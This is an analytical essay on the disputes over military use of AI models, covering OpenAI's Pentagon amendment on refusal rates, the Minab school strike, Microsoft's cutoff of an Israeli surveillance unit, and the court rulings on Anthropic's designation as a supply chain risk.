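A model's trained refusals can stop a forbidden use that the filters miss, but the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models that refuse less. Amendment P00003, which The Intercept obtained, required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. It defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It did not list the requests that the models should stop refusing.

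OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this was the final text. The government's lawyer first confirmed that it was, but withdrew the confirmation after the reporters also contacted OpenAI. The lawyer promised the correct version but gave no date. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael, offered to explain how the mistake had happened, then stopped answering The Intercept's questions. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003 that day.

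OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the Pentagon had proposed the language and removed it when OpenAI objected. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said only that the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Bliss's statement would be true even if the clause had applied for three weeks, until the two sides signed the next amendment on 27 February. Evans's statement that OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language rules that out.

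An agency could easily send out the wrong draft, though the lawyer's first answer is some evidence against that. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text, so it doesn't help. The signed version of P00003 would settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had produced it when The Intercept published its article in September.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". Her reading goes further than the wording, because a model that rarely refuses can still run behind a classifier that blocks requests. Armed forces also need models that refuse less often. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes, and a model that refused such requests would be useless for planning an air campaign.

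Still, a model that seldom refuses leaves more for the classifiers to catch. OpenAI wrote on 28 February that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work". Whether that rules out a model with minimal refusals depends on which safeguards OpenAI considers "key".

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of American operations in Iran, a missile struck an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children, according to Amnesty International figures cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk. In June the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

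American commanders were using Maven, and therefore Claude, to help choose targets in Iran, so Bloomberg asked Amodei in June whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school. He replied that Anthropic did not have access and that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said the use had not violated the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here".

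The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether the principle had been obeyed if he did not know how the model had been used. Strictly speaking, he could, because an officer might have told him that a person approved the strike but not what Claude had done beforehand. He would then have been taking the customer's word for it. If he was instead relying on his general knowledge of how Maven works, he could not rule out an exception that day. Either way, Anthropic had not checked for itself that the military had kept to its terms.

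Claude may have had nothing to do with the strike. Science Friday cited New York Times reporting that American officials thought AI was unlikely to be at fault, and the military's outdated data could explain the mistake. But the officials work for the government under suspicion, and outsiders cannot check their account. Amnesty International USA later complained that the public still had no further information about AI's possible role in choosing the target.

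Even if Claude had proposed the school as a target, the strike would not have broken Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare as long as an officer approved it. The ban covers how the military decides, so a strike can comply with it and still be a terrible mistake. To check compliance, Anthropic would need to know who approved the target and whether that person had a real chance to reject it. To learn whether its model contributed to the mistake, Anthropic would need the prompts and answers from that day. The Pentagon may have both kinds of record, and Palantir may have some, but Anthropic has neither. A developer that ran its model in the cloud and stored the prompts and answers could investigate the model's role, but it would still have to ask the military about the approval.

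Journalists uncovered some uses of Claude that Anthropic could not see for itself. On 4 March, four days after the school was hit, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes. A developer can learn from such reports that the military is using its model for targeting, but they rarely contain enough detail to show whether a particular use broke a contract.

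### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

In 2025, press reports led a technology company to enforce its terms against a military customer. On 6 August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agency recorded millions of calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank and kept them in a customised, separate area of Azure, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches inquiry into claims Israel used its tech for mass surveillance* (2025).

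Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August and said that its standard terms of service prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling for the review, and a consulting firm provided technical help. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft acted 50 days after the first report, while its review was still under way. Sources cited by Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, said that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms.

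Microsoft needed the journalists because they had sources inside the surveillance programme. CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance* notes that The Guardian cited three sources within Unit 8200. The sources explained what the stored files were for, which a cloud company may not be able to tell from how much storage a customer uses.

Microsoft could then check parts of the story because the data were on its own servers. In a statement quoted by Capital Brief, Smith said the company had found evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. A cloud provider needs usage records to run its data centres and bill customers, so it can examine them without listening to any calls. The project was also easier to check than a request to rank protesters would be, because millions of recordings take up a lot of storage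 for as long as the customer keeps them, while such a request uses almost none and is over in seconds.

Control of the servers also let Microsoft end the forbidden use by disabling particular subscriptions while it continued to provide cybersecurity services. Lawfare concluded that private companies, as well as governments, can hold "kill switches" over state surveillance. Anthropic has no such switch for Claude Gov and no usage records to compare with a newspaper's account. OpenAI's cloud arrangement could give it both, if the unpublished terms allow it to keep records and suspend service.

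An American developer would still find it harder to act against the Pentagon as Microsoft did against a foreign customer. An official who described a classified programme to a reporter could go to prison, so the first warning might never come. A company that cut off its own country's armed forces would also have to expect a much stronger response, especially after what happened to Anthropic in March.

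Microsoft's decision may not have ended the surveillance. Intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract from The Guardian's report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment. The Pentagon also has several suppliers, so if one stopped a project, the Pentagon could try to move the work to another.

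## May the government penalise a developer for refusing its terms?

The Pentagon can respond to an unwelcome usage restriction by buying from another company. In March 2026 it went further and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also kept other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the designation unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held by two votes to one that the Pentagon had lawfully excluded a supplier that refused an essential term.

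Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had acted under two statutes. Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit to review exclusions under one of them, so Lin could not hear the whole dispute.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed the older law, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010. Senators worried that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it, so as to spy on the system or deny, disrupt or degrade its function. A clear example would be a foreign intelligence service bribing a chip maker to add a hidden circuit. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Parloff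 (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called Anthropic's designation under this law unprecedented.

The newer law, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its function. Unlike the older law, its definition does not mention an "adversary", and it uses "manipulate" instead of "subvert". The D.C. Circuit had to decide whether this wording covers an American company that openly restricts its own product.

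Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The other main differences are as follows.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, other manipulation |
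| Reach of an exclusion | Technology for the Pentagon's national security systems | An agency's contracts for covered technology, and subcontracts that use the supplier |
| Warning | To congressional committees | To the supplier beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

### Lin's ruling: punishment for criticism

Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, when she issued a preliminary injunction. According to Law360's *Department Of War Appeals Injunction Over Anthropic Supply Chain Designation* (2026), she found the government's conduct "Orwellian". The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states.

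Her August ruling covered three actions: President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth's post forbidding contractors to do business with the company, and the formal designation under section 3252. She held that all three violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Supreme Court applied this protection to government contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), holding that officials generally may not end a contractor's work because of what the contractor said on a matter of public concern.

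Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew as the company became more hostile in the press. Their conduct also did not suggest that they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael kept negotiating after the designation, and the government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

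When the government punishes a public employee or contractor for speaking out, judges often weigh the value of the speech against the disruption it causes. This test, from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), lets the government restrict their speech more than an ordinary citizen's. Lin held that the test did not apply here, and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

She also found a violation of the Fifth Amendment, because the government had harmed Anthropic without first letting it respond and had shown no urgent reason for skipping that step. She further held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition. The Pentagon conceded making procedural errors, and the record contained no description of the less intrusive measures it had considered.

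Judge Lin set aside the designation and granted an injunction. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against some agencies, which had done nothing relevant or taken only interim steps.

Lin's ruling against Hegseth's order to contractors is the easiest to defend, because section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier only from certain sensitive systems. It does not let him stop a shipbuilder from using Claude for unrelated work, such as planning staff meals. Thayer, who supported the government, thought Lin undervalued the military's need for certainty about its suppliers. But he agreed that officials cannot end a court's review simply by invoking national security.

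### The D.C. Circuit: a refusal can be a risk

The three appeals judges showed in May how they might divide. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and that Judge Gregory Katsas worried it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

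Katsas began with dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he defined "manipulate" as to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as to "decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, which found no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

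The majority then applied these meanings to how Anthropic builds Claude. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes how the company trains the model to refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a written "constitution", which co-founder Jared Kaplan said teaches the model to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing government work more than once. In his terms, Anthropic controls the product's design and the product then declines to perform a function.

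Anthropic answered that it cannot reach a model already running on Pentagon systems. The majority accepted that the risk lay in new versions, but held that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The disagreement about Claude's role in an overseas operation gave the Pentagon another reason to doubt that the model would perform as intended.

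Lawyers had also argued about whether the Pentagon could have taken a milder step, such as keeping Claude out of weapons while letting contractors use it for office work. Katsas held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use by every contractor. He thought courts owe the Pentagon more deference when it assesses threats to national security.

The majority's reasoning has a gap, because the Pentagon objected to two contractual bans, and a contractual ban does not make a model refuse anything. The majority's account therefore depends on how Anthropic trains its models, and on the possibility that it will train a later version to follow the bans. That possibility is real, since a model taught to respect privacy might well refuse to help with mass surveillance. But the same risk would remain if Anthropic had signed the lawful-use clause and kept training its models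 the same way.

Other suppliers also fit the majority's definition. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", yet it says it has full discretion over filters that can block the Pentagon's requests. A company that runs such filters controls the operation of its product so as to decline some uses, arguably more directly than Anthropic did. Katsas could reply that meeting the definition is not enough, because Hegseth must also find an exclusion necessary. OpenAI's agreement gives Hegseth less reason to find that, but the choice would then be largely his, and the judges would review it with deference.

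### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought Anthropic did not fit the definition at all. She read "manipulate" together with the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not permit. She wrote that Congress did not aim the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

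In her view, the majority's reading would also force the next supplier to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

The wording gives some support to each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb, though it could have required malice for manipulation too. But if "manipulate" means any skilful control, it covers a great deal of normal business. Suppose a company sells the Army a mapping program that stops working when the licence expires. The company has designed the product to deny its use, so under the dictionary meanings it creates a supply chain risk, even if the expiry date is on the first page of the contract.

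The change from "adversary" to "any person" widens the group of people the wording covers without settling what conduct counts, so it helps the majority less than it might seem to. For example, a disgruntled engineer who hides a fault in a radar program is not a foreign adversary, but the 2018 wording would cover that engineer even on Henderson's reading, because hiding the fault is deceptive.

Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the law's legislative history points to different threats from those the majority drew from dictionary definitions, though he accepts that this history cannot decide a case by itself. Henderson also relied on the legislative history, as evidence that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage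 into a way to coerce suppliers.

Henderson's reading is more persuasive. It gives "manipulate" a meaning that fits the rest of the list, and it still lets the Pentagon act against a developer that secretly trains a model to fail. But the Pentagon would then need some evidence of deception, which is hard to find in a model that nobody can fully inspect.

### Did speech or the refusal cause the exclusion?

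The two courts' rulings on the statutes are compatible because the statutes set different tests. Lin decided that Anthropic was not an adversary likely to subvert a system. Katsas, applying a broader law, decided that it was a person who might manipulate a product, and he wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one.

Their rulings on the First Amendment are much harder to reconcile. The government can argue that part of the difference comes from what each court reviewed. Lin's case included the social media orders from Trump and Hegseth, which reached agencies and businesses outside the contract dispute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713. A judge could consistently find that the sweeping orders were retaliation and the narrower exclusion was not. But Lin also held that the formal designation under section 3252 was retaliation,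 and Hegseth made that designation on the same day as the exclusion, after the same memorandum from Michael.

Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the speech and the exclusion. He relied on the order of events, according to the extract in Reason. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay on AI and democracy in January 2026, and acted only after Anthropic refused the lawful-use term on 26 February. Katsas acknowledged Hegseth's attacks on the company's "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology", but thought that the post mainly concerned the refusal.

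An earlier order supports the same conclusion. When all three judges, including Henderson, declined to suspend the exclusion in April, they identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Henderson did not reach the speech question in September because she would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute.

The order of events is good evidence that criticism alone did not lead to the exclusion, but it does not show that the refusal alone would have. If Anthropic had declined the same term in a private letter and neither its leaders nor its staff had spoken to the press, the Pentagon would very probably still have ended the contract. It is less clear whether the Pentagon would also have declared the company a security risk. Hegseth threatened on 24 February to do so if Anthropic refused, which suggests that the refusal was enough, but by then Amodei had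 published the essay and given a newspaper interview on the subject.

Michael's memorandum is the best evidence for Lin's conclusion. It is the only explanation the government produced for the designation, and in it Michael said that the company's conduct in the press increased the risk. A government that acts for both a permitted reason and a forbidden one has to show what it would have done without the forbidden one. Lin placed that burden on the government and found that it had not met it. Katsas instead described the test as requiring Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the harm. Because the evidence is mixed, the outcome may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

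Anthropic also treated the refusal itself as protected. In its March request for a stay, it argued that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for refusing to remove safety limits from Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. If courts accepted this argument in every case, a caterer who refused an agency's price could claim a free-speech violation when the agency hired someone else. But Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a business decision and a public argument about surveillance and weapons. The government may respond to the decision by buying elsewhere, but it may not punish the company for the argument, and neither ruling offers a simple way to separate the two when they appear in the same text.

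### Notice after the decision

Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about when Anthropic should have had a chance to respond. Under section 4713, the Pentagon must normally notify a supplier before it decides, but it may delay the notice if national security urgently requires action. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider.

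Katsas held that the need to move quickly justified this order. He also held that any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. Lin had found no urgency that could justify skipping a hearing.

The Pentagon's timetable supports Lin. Its chief information officer told staff in early March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and Hegseth expected the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The Pentagon could answer that it needed to stop contractors immediately from building Claude into new systems, while removing it from old ones would take time. But Hegseth had already announced the designation on social media on 27 February, so it is hard to see what danger would have come from sending Anthropic the memorandum and waiting a week for a reply.

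The finding of harmlessness is also open to question. When Anthropic later had a chance to respond, it had to ask Hegseth to reverse his own decision, and he had written in his February post, "This decision is final."

### The bans remain undefined

Neither court settled what Anthropic's two bans mean. Lin quoted the bans, but her conclusions about retaliation, notice and the statute did not depend on their scope. Katsas mentioned the dispute over whether the bans covered the overseas operation and treated that uncertainty as a reason for the Pentagon's concern.

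An interpretation of the terms might have affected that reasoning. If Michael was right that they clearly permitted the use, the Pentagon had no doubt about what they allowed, but it was unsure whether Anthropic might still, in his words, "cause their software to stop working."

The rulings concern what the government may do to a company that insists on usage restrictions. They therefore don't help a drafter write terms for cases in which an officer can only veto a strike, or an agency buys people's browsing histories.

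### What other contractors may do

Hegseth's post of 27 February, which told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, went beyond the law. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, advised in March that the contract clauses under section 3252 apply only to the performance of covered defence contracts. The government backed away from the post during argument in the California case, and JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* concluded that the post had no legal effect.

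A company that makes both airliners and fighter jets can therefore use Claude to answer its airline customers' emails. It still cannot use Claude on covered systems in its Pentagon work, because the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713. Lin's decision to set aside the other designation does not change this.

The exclusion also does not automatically apply to other agencies. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, as of April, the government had issued no government-wide exclusion order. Agencies had nevertheless stopped using Claude in February because Trump ordered them to in a post. Lin later held that his order was unlawful retaliation.

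Contractors may avoid Anthropic more than the law requires. A large company can keep its military and civilian work on separate computers, but a supplier with 40 employees and one software team may find it cheaper to stop using Claude altogether than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon project. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in a Law360 article, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, that contractors assess whether to stop using Claude entirely. Anthropic had told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

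Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that the ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Katsas held that the government had not punished speech, but a supplier that reads Michael's memorandum may still decide that it is safest to refuse a term in private. The public would then learn less about which limits developers had asked for.

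Both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Lin wrote that it is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Katsas held that the First Amendment did not oblige it to continue its relationship with Anthropic. Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's contracts. The company also could not easily win new ones on its old terms, because Hegseth's January memorandum requires lawful-use language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. A victory would mainly allow contractors to use Claude in their own work. For example, an engineer at an aircraft company could use it to write test software for a Pentagon project.

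Losing a sale is the ordinary consequence for a developer that insists on a restriction. The courts disagree about whether the government may also impose a security designation that affects the developer's involvement in other firms' contracts.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also objected to the lack of advance notice and pointed to the conflict with Lin's ruling.

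Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported their argument that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and is consistent with Catholic teaching.

Full courts grant few such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are not much to base a prediction on, particularly in a dispute over military suppliers. He wrote on 20 November, and no ruling on the petition had appeared by early December.

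If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment. The Pentagon's exclusion would stay in force in the meantime unless the judges also suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April. The full court could adopt Henderson's reading of the statute and rule for Anthropic without deciding whether the government had punished the company for its speech.

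## Who should set the limits: developers, the executive or Congress?

A court can decide whether the Pentagon treated Anthropic lawfully without deciding who should limit the military's use of AI. Trump administration officials argued that the executive should decide, within the law. Anthropic claimed the right to attach conditions to what it sells, and several senators and legal scholars wanted Congress to write the rules.

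### The argument for the executive

The executive's argument starts from the premise that people who decide how a country fights should answer to its citizens. Voters elect the president and Hegseth answers to the president, but nobody elected Dario Amodei. Thayer, whose institute filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case, wrote that "profit-seeking corporations" should not define the terms of war.

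The argument also rests on the practical premise that a supplier's conditions can endanger troops in combat. Michael gave the example of a missile barrage that leaves 90 seconds to respond. Thayer's institute adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter essential technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

Finally, the executive's supporters argue that the law already forbids the worst uses. In his June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, President Trump wrote that commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties (White House). If these arguments are right, a company should either sell the military its model for every lawful use or not sell it to the military at all.

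But voters can hold officials to account only for actions they know about. Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, first asked the Pentagon about its AI safeguards in March and was still asking for the contracts in July. The law also leaves large gaps, and the officials who would benefit from a permissive reading are usually the first to interpret it.

The executive's defenders can reply that war requires secrecy, and that inspectors general and congressional committees exist to check what the public cannot see, while a company's board has no comparable duty to the public. The point about companies is fair, but the argument for relying on congressional oversight is weak when a senator on the relevant committee cannot get the contracts.

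The argument from accountability is also much weaker against a developer whose conditions the Pentagon accepted in advance than against one that interferes during an operation. A usage restriction binds the Pentagon only if one of its officials accepts it, directly or through a prime contractor. If Hegseth signed a contract that banned autonomous weapons, an accountable official would have chosen that limit. Michael's best answer is that he inherited terms that other people had signed. But the government can end almost any contract for its own convenience, so it need not keep an inherited limit for long.

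### The argument for developers

Anthropic argues that a company may decline to sell a product for a job the product can't do safely. It also argues that the developer knows the model's failures better than the customer does, because it has seen them in training and testing, and that the customer can buy from someone else.

In a March brief supporting Anthropic, fourteen scholars agreed that current models are too unreliable for autonomous targeting (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). They drew a contrast with Waymo, which holds its self-driving cars to a standard of "demonstrably safe AI".

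Expertise about a model's failures supports only the weapons ban, however. To defend the surveillance ban, Anthropic needs a moral argument.

The theologians object to both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons on moral grounds. Catholic teaching holds that the smallest competent body, such as a family, town or state, should make each decision, but mass surveillance gives a distant central authority the power to monitor and judge individuals. The theologians also argue that someone must judge whether an attack is proportionate and spares civilians, and that this takes practical wisdom, which pattern matching cannot replace. They would therefore oppose even a reliable autonomous weapon, whereas Amodei might accept one.

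A moral objection explains why a company may refuse to take part, but not why the Pentagon should defer to the company's view. Other companies will have other views. A developer with large sales in China, for example, could forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan, and it would be exercising the same freedom as Anthropic. Anyone who supports Anthropic's limits but not this one must think the content of a limit matters, and then someone other than the developer has to judge that content.

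Developers also know much less about war than about their models. Anthropic might know that Claude misreads one satellite image in 50, but not that tired night-shift analysts misread one in 20. Given those error rates, the Pentagon could reasonably prefer the model.

Anthropic could answer both points by saying that it doesn't ask for deference. The Pentagon is free to reject its conditions, just as it would reject those of the company protecting its Chinese sales. This is a good answer if the developer states its conditions before the sale and the Pentagon can buy from another supplier, which it could not do in early February.

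### The argument for Congress

Surveillance and lethal force affect people who have no contract with the Pentagon. Rules on them should therefore be public, outlast any particular official or deal, and come from people whom voters can remove. The AI contracts are mostly secret. Directive 3000.09 is public, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. A statute can meet all three conditions, which is why Tillipman wants Congress to act.

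Congress may not be able to keep up with AI development. It usually sets defence policy through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which it passes almost every year. The act for fiscal year 2026 told the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the research institute LawAI, points out that developers release new frontier models many times a year. The act also counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it annually. A targeting tool whose mistakes might kill people could fall outside the required assessments if it had only 40 expert users.

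Congress might also allow uses that developers would forbid. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed rules for autonomous weapons while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association.

Supporters of legislation can answer that an annual bill lets Congress correct its mistakes every year. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them. Voters can at least read a permissive law and campaign against it, which they cannot do with a secret contract clause.

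Legislation could work alongside limits set by the executive and developers. Congress could set a minimum that applied to everyone, the Pentagon could adopt stricter policies, and a developer could still decline to sell. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over autonomous weapons and purchased data because Congress had set so few rules on either.

### Do arms makers restrict their customers?

Michael's comparison with Boeing leaves out most of the limits that arms makers set. Besides safety limits on speed and load, they often restrict who may repair equipment or see its technical data.

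The repair and data restrictions have also caused disputes. In its summary of the 2027 defence bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee said the bill would let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions and make contractors justify restrictions on technical data. The senators evidently thought that a supplier's restrictions could harm the military, but requiring the supplier to justify them is much milder than declaring it a security risk.

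Governments usually set the limits on what a weapon may be used for. American law allows foreign governments to use US-supplied weapons only for certain purposes, such as legitimate self-defence and internal security. In 2024 the Biden administration gave Ukraine long-range ATACMS missiles but for months refused to let it fire them into Russia. The United States therefore accepts that a seller may limit how a weapon is used, even during a war. Its objection to Anthropic depends on the seller being a private company and the buyer being the American government.

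An arms maker has less need for contractual limits on use because it can refuse a use by not making the weapon. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016. Anthropic cannot rule out one use of a general-purpose model this way, so it must restrict that use or withhold the whole model.

The comparison with arms makers therefore supports Anthropic's position on weapons more than Michael suggested, but it doesn't extend to the surveillance ban, which has no close equivalent in the arms trade.

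### What happens when only one company refuses?

Competition weakens both sides' arguments. If the Pentagon can easily buy an equally good model from another company, Anthropic's refusal is not a veto, and Hegseth had little reason to fear it. But in that case the refusal also protects nobody, because the Pentagon will use the other model for the same work. Anthropic therefore cannot fully rely on both the claim that the Pentagon is free to buy elsewhere and the claim that its limits keep the public safe.

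The protection offered by developers' refusals shrinks quickly as the number of possible suppliers grows. Suppose a surveillance project needs one willing supplier, and each possible supplier has a 70 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. With one possible supplier, the project has a 70 per cent chance of being blocked. With four, all of them must refuse, and the chance falls to about 24 per cent. With eight, it is under 6 per cent.

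In practice, companies watch each other. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the eight agreements of 1 May would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about lawful-use terms. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. Both motives are plausible, and the agreements would have served either. Public criticism can push companies toward stricter terms, as it did with OpenAI's surveillance terms in March.

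The administration has since made it easier for agencies to do without any one developer. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring in advanced models quickly from multiple vendors and to adapt open-source technology. If the Pentagon runs an open model under a permissive licence, it may not need to accept any developer's conditions.

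One company's refusal can still matter if its model is clearly better than the alternatives or would take months to replace. Refusing also lets employees and shareholders avoid taking part in something they think is wrong. But the use itself would be prevented only if every capable supplier refused. Suppliers that agreed to refuse together might face antitrust questions, whereas Congress could impose the same rule on all of them.

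### Ukraine and Israel

A supplier's power to limit military use depends heavily on whether the customer has alternatives. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, after the Russian invasion of 2022. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. Ukraine objected but kept using the service because it had no real substitute. Starlink is not an AI model, but the case is a strong example of the danger that supporters of the executive describe, in which a private supplier limits a military use in the middle of a war.

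Israel had more choice, since Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon when Microsoft cut it off. The Guardian reported in October 2025, citing leaked Israeli documents, that Project Nimbus, Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, forbids the two companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. Hegseth asked for much the same thing five years after that contract.

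### Orders from the executive

Trump's NSPM-11 went further than Hegseth's January memorandum on lawful-use language. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads NSPM-11 as ordering "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with AI companies that want to limit the government's use of their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

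When the government ends a contract for convenience, it normally pays the supplier for the work already done. If it instead ends the contract for default, it treats the supplier as having broken the contract and may charge the supplier for the extra cost of a replacement. A developer that only insists on a limit the government accepted has not broken the contract, so it should be able to challenge a termination for default.

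Read literally, the order could apply to companies that the Pentagon still favours. OpenAI's amendment on commercially acquired data arguably forbids some lawful surveillance, and Google's wording on weapons could forbid some lawful attacks. Officials may not think the order prohibits those clauses, but a developer negotiating a new contract would have good reason to ask whether it does.

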